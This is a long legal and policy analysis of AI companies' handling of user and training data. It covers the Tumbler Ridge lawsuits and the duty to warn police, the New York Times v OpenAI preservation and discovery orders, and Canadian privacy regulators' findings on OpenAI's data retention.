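Parliament could still add a duty by amendment, or the government could add one by regulation. The bill was before a House of Commons committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Geist told the committee in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations.

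Europe already has a duty of this kind. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act says that a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises even a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers both past crimes and likely future ones. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, meaning a service that stores information at a user's request.

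If Canada did create a duty to report, it would not conflict with PIPEDA, which permits any disclosure that the law requires. But if the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a Canadian statute requiring OpenAI to send a user's messages straight to the RCMP could directly conflict with it. The drafters could avoid much of that conflict by letting a company send the warning first and the messages later, through a court order or an agreement between the two governments.

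### The lawsuits and the commissioner's order

Patriquin (2026), in *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*, reported the first suit, which Cia Edmonds filed in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March 2026. Her daughter, Maya Gebala, had survived bullet wounds to the head and neck. Sagan (2026), in *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI*, reported that the families of seven victims, including Gebala's, sued in the federal court for Northern California on 29 April. Witnesses filed thirty more suits around the start of September. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking out of mediation. The province itself had sued by 22 September, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

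OpenAI wants the American cases moved to Canada. It argues that the victims, the shooter and the police officers were all there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*.

The plaintiffs allege negligence, so they must show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care. American courts do not usually hold one person liable for failing to warn about another. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company has no patient and makes no diagnosis, but OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban. The families also have an argument that does not depend on a duty to warn, namely that ChatGPT was a defective product whose answers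 made the attack more likely. If they won on that ground alone, the ruling would do little to clarify when a company must call the police.

The failure-to-warn claim creates a deterrent to scanning users' chats because it relies on the company's flag, its internal debate and its decision not to refer the user to the police. A company that had never scanned the chats would not have generated that evidence. Companies could respond to the claim by reporting more users, but they could also monitor less, for example by moving customers to systems where the company cannot see the content.

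British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner is pursuing a separate inquiry. According to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the office first asked OpenAI about its policies, its practices and its applications' interactions with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply. In June the commissioner opened an investigation, and in September the commissioner ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review the order, and the commissioner's office announced the challenge on 27 October.

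The investigation is mainly about how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, rather than the lack of a report to police in June 2025. It is examining whether that use was appropriate given that the replies might influence behaviour. This could be the more far-reaching question, since it would bring what a chatbot tells a troubled user within privacy law. The RCMP has had less trouble getting records. In September a spokesman said every company that had received a request in the police investigation had complied.

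### The order to unseal the chats

In the California cases, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the shooter's chat logs secret. American courts presume that the public may see documents filed in a case, so anyone who wants them sealed must give specific, compelling reasons. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the defendants had not given such reasons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out her reasoning.

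Corley found a "blanket" sealing request particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the messages. OpenAI had pointed to the continuing RCMP investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for sealing. OpenAI had also invoked British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that in more than a month no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest, and that the provincial government opposed the sealing. OpenAI also had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT.

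The privacy argument was awkward for OpenAI because the company was relying on British Columbia's law in San Francisco while fighting the regulator who enforces that law in British Columbia. A company can consistently believe that a law protects its users and that a regulator has demanded too much. But it is hard to argue that the province's law requires secrecy when the province's government and regulator both want more disclosure.

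Corley set the release for 8 December and allowed only narrow redactions. Conversations with tactical advice or instructions for making explosives and other weapons will not be released yet, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing them. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) adds that the order withholds some names for safety reasons. Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because how ChatGPT answered someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems is a central issue in the cases.

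The order decides only whether the public may read these logs. It does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent or should have called the police, or whether the cases belong in Canada. Corley also did not hold that the Stored Communications Act can never apply to a chatbot. He found that OpenAI did not show that the Act applied, which it had to do, so a company with a fuller argument could try again. Other judges need not follow a federal trial court's ruling.

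There are serious arguments for and against applying the Act to chatbots. An email provider carries a message from one person to another, while a ChatGPT user is writing to the provider's own software. If that makes OpenAI the intended recipient, the Act would allow it to consent to disclosure. But people also use chatbots to store and process private documents, which resembles the computing services Congress had in mind in 1986. If the Act did not apply, companies could more easily warn foreign police, but users would lose a federal rule that stops a provider from volunteering their chats to the American government when there is no emergency.

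Lee, a lawyer in British Columbia, concludes from the ruling that companies can disclose chats at their sole discretion. That overstates their discretion over Canadian users' chats, because PIPEDA and the provincial act still limit voluntary disclosure. Lee's claim that police generally need a judge's authorisation to demand chats is better supported. Lee also sees a strong argument that the Canadian constitution's protection against unreasonable searches covers chats, though apparently no Canadian appeal court has decided the point.

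### How low the threshold should be

An attacker may never type the evidence that OpenAI's old threshold for reporting users required. But people who plan school attacks often reveal something in advance. In the early 2000s, the US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 school attacks and found that in 81% of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. An attacker today may reveal such plans to a chatbot. Most false reports do much less harm than a missed warning, which can lead to several deaths.

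But that study started from attacks and worked backwards, so it can't be used to estimate how many people talk about violence and never commit any. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, they far outnumber attackers. Because attackers are so rare, a store of flagged chats contains mostly innocent people's conversations, and reports to the police would also be mostly about innocent people.

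A false report can do lasting damage. In 2022 Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times how a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the police investigated and cleared him. Google still refused to restore his account, and he lost years of emails and photographs.

A police visit may endanger a person in crisis. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. That October, it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. No police force could visit them all, and visits would leave many of them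 worse off.

Companies must already report child sexual abuse material, and that system shows that a legal duty can lower the quality of reports. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found in 2024 that American police could not tell which of the many reports they received were urgent, partly because many lacked basic details. A company risks a penalty if it fails to report and loses almost nothing by reporting too much. A duty to report violence would create the same incentive to over-report unless the law narrowly defined when it applied.

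Lower reporting thresholds could also keep people from talking about violent thoughts at all. The best evidence comes from research on therapists. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients were associated with a rise of about 5% in homicides. The proposed explanation is that patients hide their violent thoughts, or therapists avoid patients who might have them. This is only one statistical study, and a chatbot that gives tactical advice is not a therapist, but the finding suggests that a duty to warn can lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

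These objections apply more strongly to some changes than others. Requiring a threat to be credible is more valuable than requiring it to be imminent. If a reviewer finds a real target, some sign of intent and no plausible fictional setting, the lack of a date is a weak reason not to report the user, because the attacker may not have picked one yet. Dropping the imminence requirement in such cases would add far fewer reports than referring every violent conversation to the police, and self-harm could stay under a separate rule that leads to a crisis service instead. Based on the reported facts, the June 2025 account might have met this revised standard.

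It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received a warning about a shopping mall eight months before an attack on a school, and they would have had to act on it effectively. There is also little evidence about how well the new criteria work. In his letter, O'Leary promises transparency about referrals but doesn't say how many there have been or how many the police considered useful. Bill C-34's rule on disclosing thresholds would help outsiders judge a company's policy, but they would need data on outcomes to judge how well it works.

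### Warnings between companies

OpenAI missed the shooter's second account. A banned user can also go to a competitor, whose reviewers will see a new customer with no history. AI companies could warn each other, but a warning about a person contains personal data, so sharing it needs a legal basis, as a police report does.

Section 7(3)(d.1) of PIPEDA lets one organisation give personal information to another if that is reasonable for investigating a broken agreement or a breach of the law, and if asking for the person's consent could be expected to compromise the investigation. A breach of a chatbot's terms of use might count as a broken agreement. In the EU, a company could try to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, but Article 10 of the GDPR tightly restricts private registers of criminal offences, and a shared list of suspected attackers would closely resemble one.

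The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the model best known in the industry. It allows, but does not require, companies to share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a hostile server or the method of an attack, with each other and with the government, even where other laws would forbid it. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act then protects the company from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts the sharing from antitrust law.

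The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and, in early 2026, extended it only to 30 September 2026. Companies have therefore had to check whether its protections were in force before relying on them, and a lawyer who is unsure will usually advise against sharing.

The Act also fits some AI threats much better than others. A new technique for getting malware out of a chatbot could count as a cyber threat indicator, and one company can describe it to another without naming anybody. A teenager who writes about shooting people is not a cyber threat, and a warning about that teenager has to include the personal information that identifies them. A statute for violent users could borrow the Act's defined categories and legal protection, but it would need a safeguard other than anonymity.

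The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023. Members that find an account breaking their rules on child sexual exploitation can share signals such as a username or an email address. A company that receives a signal is supposed to check the account against its own rules before it acts. If companies shared signals about violent users under the same rule, one company's mistaken flag would lead to another review, not automatically to a ban from every major chatbot.

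## A copyright lawsuit that stopped ChatGPT from deleting chats

In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted, and the company had to do so for more than four months. A judge can issue this kind of order, called a preservation order, to stop a party from deleting records before discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand relevant records to the other.

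The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT reproduces articles in its answers, which lets people read them without paying. Users' chats became evidence because of the second allegation. Judge Sidney Stein presides over the case. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on disputes about evidence, and the parties can appeal her rulings to Stein.

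### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order requiring OpenAI to keep all of ChatGPT's output logs, the records of prompts and answers. Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that privacy laws around the world give users a right to deletion. By May it still had not said it would keep any of those chats, and the publishers had told Wang there were a great many. *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

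According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses using the API without a zero-data-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. Customers with such an agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their data.

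The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, pointing out that users could no longer delete a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status. Wang (2025) refused in a second *Order*. She described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If many users did this, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying.

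OpenAI (2025) appealed to Stein on 3 June. It argued that it already kept tens of billions of chats, far more than anyone could analyse, and that the publishers had no evidence that infringers deleted more chats than other users. By the publishers' own estimate, at least 99.994% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims. The theory that infringers delete more was especially weak for API customers, who cannot delete individual logs. Stein rejected the appeal on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

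Wang's concern about a biased sample was reasonable, but OpenAI could test it by comparing a small sample of deleted chats with a sample of the others, without keeping every deleted chat. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang endorsed OpenAI's proposal to do that but left the order in force in the meantime. She said the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Users had almost no say in this. When an outsider asked to join the case to object, the court refused on procedural grounds.

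### Why the order did not override the GDPR

Wang's order did not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR because it came from an American court, so it did not by itself excuse OpenAI from deleting a French user's chats.

OpenAI's best defence in Europe was the exception for legal claims, which also applies to claims in courts outside Europe but covers only data that is necessary for the claim. To satisfy a European regulator, OpenAI would have had to argue that it needed to keep the chats, while telling Stein that keeping them served no useful purpose. It could have replied that obeying the order was necessary even if the chats were not useful, because an American court can punish a party that destroys evidence.

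In 2009 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, advised companies on American discovery that they could keep data relevant to a specific or imminent lawsuit, but could not store personal data at random in case somebody sued. Wang's order falls between these two cases, since the lawsuit was specific but nearly all of the chats were irrelevant to it.

Giving European chats to the publishers would also have raised a problem under Article 48 of the GDPR. A foreign court's demand for personal data has force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Otherwise the company needs one of the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. One of those grounds also covers legal claims, but it too applies only if the transfer is necessary.

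American courts do not consider themselves bound by such rules. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not stop an American judge from ordering a party to produce evidence, though the judge should still weigh the other country's interests and consider whether the evidence is available another way.

OpenAI could have asked for that weighing on behalf of its European users, but it raised foreign law only in general terms. In its May letter, it said the order made it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments". In its June appeal, it relied on relevance, cost and privacy without citing the GDPR. On its website, OpenAI asked whether the order violated the GDPR but did not answer. It wrote that it was complying "because we must follow the law" and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. It may have been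 cautious because European regulators could have used an admission against it.

If the exception for legal claims did not apply, Wang required OpenAI to keep chats that the GDPR required it to erase. The parties settled the dispute before she or Stein had to decide that question.

### The October 2025 settlement

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. The parties negotiated the agreement and Wang approved it. It divided the data into three groups.

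- OpenAI no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK.
- It had to keep the other chats it had already set aside. OpenAI describes these as limited data from April to September 2025, in a store that only a small legal and security team can open.
- It had to go on preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 website domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

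Most of the named domains belong to little-known news sites, and a few have Spanish or British addresses, so some European chats may have stayed under the order. But keeping the logs of selected accounts is much easier to defend as necessary than keeping everyone's.

The agreement doesn't explain why the European data no longer had to be preserved. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan attribute the change to privacy compliance. This is plausible, because the exempted countries all have the GDPR or a similar law. Sorting chats by location removed most of the conflict without a ruling, but by then OpenAI had kept some Europeans' deleted chats for months longer than it had promised. The exemption didn't cover chats that Americans deleted in the same weeks.

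### The demand for 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, and in July they asked Wang for 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample came from chats OpenAI kept in the ordinary way between December 2022 and November 2024. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it excluded deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, so it did not draw on the data kept under the preservation order.

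OpenAI began de-identifying the sample, removing names and other details to make the records hard to link to a person. The two sides then disagreed about the terms of their agreement. The publishers expected to receive all 20 million chats, while OpenAI said it had offered them as a pool to search.

OpenAI (2025) set out its alternative in an appeal that December. It would search the chats for specific terms or for strings of words that also appear in the publishers' articles, and hand over the matches. Classifiers would label the rest by type, so that the parties could measure how people use ChatGPT without reading what they wrote. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million.

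On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that chats without any news articles were relevant too, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on what people do with ChatGPT. She also pointed to a California case in which Anthropic was to give music publishers five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its records, so the California court had never weighed users' privacy against disclosure.

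Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, he found that she had adequately weighed privacy against relevance and did not have to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 appeal ruling that protected thousands of wiretapped conversations. Stein answered that the people in that case had been recorded secretly and perhaps illegally, while ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words.

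Stein reviewed Wang's rulings only for serious mistakes. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he wrote that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Another judge could still prefer a search. But the company being sued runs the search, and the other side cannot easily check what it missed.

### How well the safeguards protect users

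Both judges relied on three safeguards: sampling, de-identification and a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it.

Sampling protects only the people whose chats are left out, and the sample can grow. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. That is more than four times the original sample.

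The protective order is enforceable, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. But the opposing lawyers and experts can still read the chats. In the wiretap case, the appeal court had found a protective order insufficient for that reason.

De-identification is weakest on free text. OpenAI told Stein that its software was not designed to remove information that is private but does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details or trading strategies. Suppose a woman writes that she teaches chemistry at the only secondary school on an island and wants to divorce her husband, the ferry captain. Software could remove her name, her email address and the name of the island, but her neighbours would still recognise her. Text like this would probably still be personal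 data under the GDPR.

People have been identified from much shorter texts. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and two New York Times reporters worked out who one of them was. Language models have since made such guessing much easier. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as where they lived and what they earned. Its first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and it could still infer many of these facts after a commercial tool had anonymised the comments. An investigator who can narrow down a person's town, age and job still has to find their name, but has far fewer people to check.

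Heavier redaction can ruin the evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. Wang called it "unusable", according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026). OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complained that this version still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches.

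### Whether privacy was a pretext

The News Plaintiffs (2025) told Wang in November 2025 that OpenAI's concern for users was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. Wang was also doubtful, and asked why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million chats if it never meant to hand them over. OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies chats before analysing them, even if no person will read them.

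In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI. They allege that the company claimed for two years that it could not readily search its logs, although it already had tools to do so. They say that by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million de-identified chats for an internal project on whether its models reproduced protected text. They also allege that it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million chats in the sample. OpenAI's spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*).

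Critics can also argue that OpenAI created much of the privacy problem by storing tens of billions of conversations. Many users want their chat history, so the storage benefits them too. But nobody could have demanded chats from 2022 if the company had deleted chats by default after, say, a year. Stein's reasoning depended partly on OpenAI having kept these chats in the normal course of business.

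The Times has been inconsistent as well. It resisted giving OpenAI the logs of the newspaper's staff using an internal AI tool, citing reporters' privilege, and Wang refused to order it to hand them over. OpenAI had a selfish reason to invoke privacy, but that does not weaken its users' interest in it. The users had no lawyer in the case, and only OpenAI argued for their privacy.

OpenAI now relies on the sample it fought to withhold. In a brief filed on 23 October 2026, it said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 chats. The publishers dispute that the sample is representative, arguing that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up news online. OpenAI could have produced the same count by searching the chats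 itself, without giving them to anyone. But the publishers would then have had to trust OpenAI's search, and they accuse the company of lying about its ability to search.

The court has not yet decided whether training on the articles was fair use. The publishers have asked it to rule on training without a trial, and were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

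### A reason to keep fewer logs

Under American discovery rules, whether a company must hand over a record depends on whether the record is relevant and the demand is proportionate. The rules contain no general exemption for records kept for safety. A chat stored to catch fraudsters can therefore become evidence in a copyright case, a divorce or a dispute between business partners. It may also become public, since a judge decided to unseal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats.

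Any stored chat may later cost an AI company money, embarrass it or help somebody sue it, which discourages the company from keeping misuse logs. The preservation order clearly showed the advantage of storing nothing, since customers with zero data retention were exempt from the start. Internal testing carries a similar risk. OpenAI's project on reproduced text helped it build a filter that blocks such text, and the publishers now cite the project against the company.

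US law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence as soon as it should expect a lawsuit. If the company destroys records on purpose, a court can tell the jury to assume that they would have hurt its case. AI companies already face dozens of copyright cases, so suddenly keeping records for less time could look like destroying evidence. The deterrent to keeping records is therefore probably stronger for new products and for companies that nobody has sued yet.

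There is little sign so far that companies are keeping less data because of this case. Five months after Stein's ruling, Anthropic began requiring storage for its most capable models, then backed down because of customers' own privacy and confidentiality rules. Under its planned alternative, customers would hold the monitoring data, which could change who has to answer a demand for logs. American discovery covers records in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and OpenAI has told the New York court that Enterprise chats do not meet this test. If judges accept that argument, companies will have a legal as well as a commercial reason to leave the logs with customers.

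Sam Altman suggested in June 2025 that conversations with an AI should be privileged, like those with a doctor or lawyer. That would remove most of the deterrent, but it could also keep evidence of OpenAI's own wrongdoing out of court. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers a narrower model. It privileges the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to approved safety organisations, but leaves the patient's original record available to the courts. A similar rule for AI could shield a company's misuse reviews and test results. It would not have kept the 20 million chats out of the New York case, because those were original records.

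## Deleting training data that auditors may need: the Canadian findings on OpenAI

The New York dispute was about users' chats. AI companies also store the text used to train their models, most of it copied from public websites, and it describes many people who have never used a chatbot. Privacy law pushes companies to delete this text once they have finished with it, but an auditor may need it years later.

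### What old training data can show

Training data can help explain where a harmful behaviour came from. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion links to captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. He found more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and later released a version without the links it had identified. If LAION had deleted the list after the first generators were trained, nobody could have shown that those generators were trained on real abuse images.

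Auditors also need the data to check test scores, because a high score means little if the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI's researchers admitted in their 2020 paper on GPT-3 that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining would cost too much. They searched for passages, usually 13 words long, that appeared in both the tests and the training data, and marked the scores that looked affected. An outsider would need the same data to repeat that search.

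A company may also claim to have removed certain material from its training data, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous or one person's posts. To check this, an auditor needs both the old dataset and the new one, because a page missing from the new dataset may never have been in the old one.

The EU's AI Act gives market regulators access to the training data of high-risk systems, but it doesn't require companies to keep the data for any set period. Its long retention periods apply to documentation about datasets. A privacy rule that forces a company to delete old training data is therefore usually a legal barrier to auditing rather than a direct conflict with the Act.

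### What the Canadian regulators found

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings on ChatGPT on 6 May 2026, after a three-year investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had taken more than 99% of these models' pre-training text from public sources, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The sources included social media and forums where people discuss their health and politics. The regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information for that purpose and had not obtained valid consent.

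According to the full report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI had set retention periods for some data, such as up to three years for chats used in training, but had no schedule for the scraped text. It stored that text "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models, which could mean indefinitely, since there is always another model to train.

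OpenAI argued that keeping the data lets its researchers repeat a training run with different settings, examine how the data affected a model, and improve their filters. The regulators replied that the data probably included pages that their authors had since corrected or taken down. The raw text might also contain pirated and adult material that OpenAI filters out before training, and such a large store could attract thieves. All four regulators found that OpenAI's retention practices had broken the law.

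Canadian privacy law contains no explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw their consent, and a company without consent or another legal basis has to delete their data. OpenAI told the regulators that removing a person from a trained model is "not currently feasible". Training adjusts billions of numerical weights repeatedly, each adjustment building on the earlier ones, so the influence of a single page spreads through the model, and OpenAI has no record of which page changed which weight.

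Instead, OpenAI puts a person's verified details, such as a name, on a blocklist. Filters then stop ChatGPT from displaying those details or answering questions about them, and OpenAI removes them from future training runs. It does this only if it can confirm that the information belongs to the person asking, which is often impossible for someone with a common name. It may also refuse requests from public figures, whom it generally identifies by whether they have a Wikipedia page.

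Blocking a name can affect the wrong people. In late 2024 ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer", a name that many men share, and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. The company can now block single facts about a public figure instead of the whole name. But to keep someone out of ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI has to store that person's details on a list for as long as the block lasts.

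The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada eventually accepted this approach, largely because OpenAI had retired both models and built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training. The tool limits what new models learn about people, but OpenAI still collects and stores the unmasked text, so the tool does little to reduce what a thief could steal or an auditor could search.

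### The archive for retired datasets

OpenAI told the regulators that it retires a dataset once it no longer needs it for training or for reproducing research. It then keeps the dataset only as a "historical benchmark for scientific integrity purposes", for example to show that past research was valid. The raw data sits in a locked archive that a small group of employees can open. The federal office found that this could be reasonable on four conditions:

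- strong protections prevent anyone from using the archive to develop models;
- OpenAI moves each dataset there as soon as model development no longer requires it;
- people keep their privacy rights over any personal information in the archive;
- OpenAI regularly reconsiders whether it still needs each dataset.

OpenAI agreed, and had until 6 November 2026 to report to the regulators that the controls were in place.

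The archive is much better for auditors than deletion, but it has large gaps. The federal office approved it only for future datasets "collected lawfully". The office had just found that OpenAI broke the law in collecting the data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its approval does not cover the datasets that an investigator of the original ChatGPT would want. The regulators also did not order OpenAI to destroy those datasets, so their status is unclear. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators concluded that OpenAI has not obtained consent for scraped data and cannot obtain it. On that view, it is hard to see how any scraped dataset containing personal information could count as lawfully collected there.

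The purpose of keeping the data is also narrow. OpenAI originally gave auditing as a reason to keep it, but showing that past research was valid is different from finding out why a current product harmed someone. An outside audit could arguably count as "scientific integrity", but OpenAI's commitments don't give outsiders the right to conduct one.

Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), left the retention issue unresolved. Section 23 of Quebec's privacy law requires companies to destroy or anonymise personal information once they have fulfilled the purposes for which they collected it. OpenAI argued that keeping training data was directly related to the purpose it had disclosed to users. The CAI replied that the disclosure would then have to be specific, and that OpenAI had not properly told ChatGPT users that it might keep their information as a historical reference.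 Telling only people who asked about retention periods was not enough. The CAI recommended that OpenAI either tell users specifically that it might keep their information, or destroy or anonymise it.

A clearer notice at sign-up might satisfy the CAI where users are concerned, but it would not reach people who never signed up, who wrote or appear in most of the scraped text. Anonymising billions of web pages would be no easier than de-identifying the chats in the New York case, and heavy redaction could make the pages just as useless to an auditor.

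In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the law professor Scassa (2026) attributes the regulators' split mainly to differences in their statutes. Scassa describes the federal outcome as a negotiated solution that probably avoids litigation, but thinks its reliance on implied consent "moves closer to fantasy". In Scassa's view, the federal office was using consent in the role that legitimate interests have under the GDPR, because Parliament has not updated the law. Quebec's statute is the only one of the four that has been overhauled recently, and it produced one of the least favourable results for OpenAI. A modern privacy law therefore may not make it easier to keep data for audits unless its drafters have considered audits.

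### Whether a model contains the data it learned from

Deleting a dataset achieves less if the model still contains the data. In that case, a company that stores an old model for auditors would also be storing personal data, so the retention rules would apply to the model itself.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights record only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The EDPB, the body of EU privacy regulators, declined to adopt that as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, says regulators must assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone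 else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

A company that claims its model is anonymous has to document the claim, including how well the model resists attempts to extract training data or work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If the model produces a plausible address, testers need the training data to tell whether the model memorised it or made it up. Deleting the data early can therefore make it harder to prove that the model is anonymous.

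If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to it as well as to the dataset. The opinion says regulators can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or even the model. The harsher remedy has an American precedent from 2021, when the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. If a model is anonymous, the opinion says that unlawful training should not affect the legality of using the model later.

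Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases, and in November 2025 two of them answered it differently within a week. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, which took place outside the UK. On 4 November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled against Getty on this point because the model's weights did not store the photographs and never had. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* notes that the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026.

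On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society that had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The court found that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, according to AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025). Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the model gave the words of the lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100%. The exception for text and data mining did not cover the memorised lyrics because they serve no further analysis. The court also granted an injunction and ordered disclosure, as TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports.

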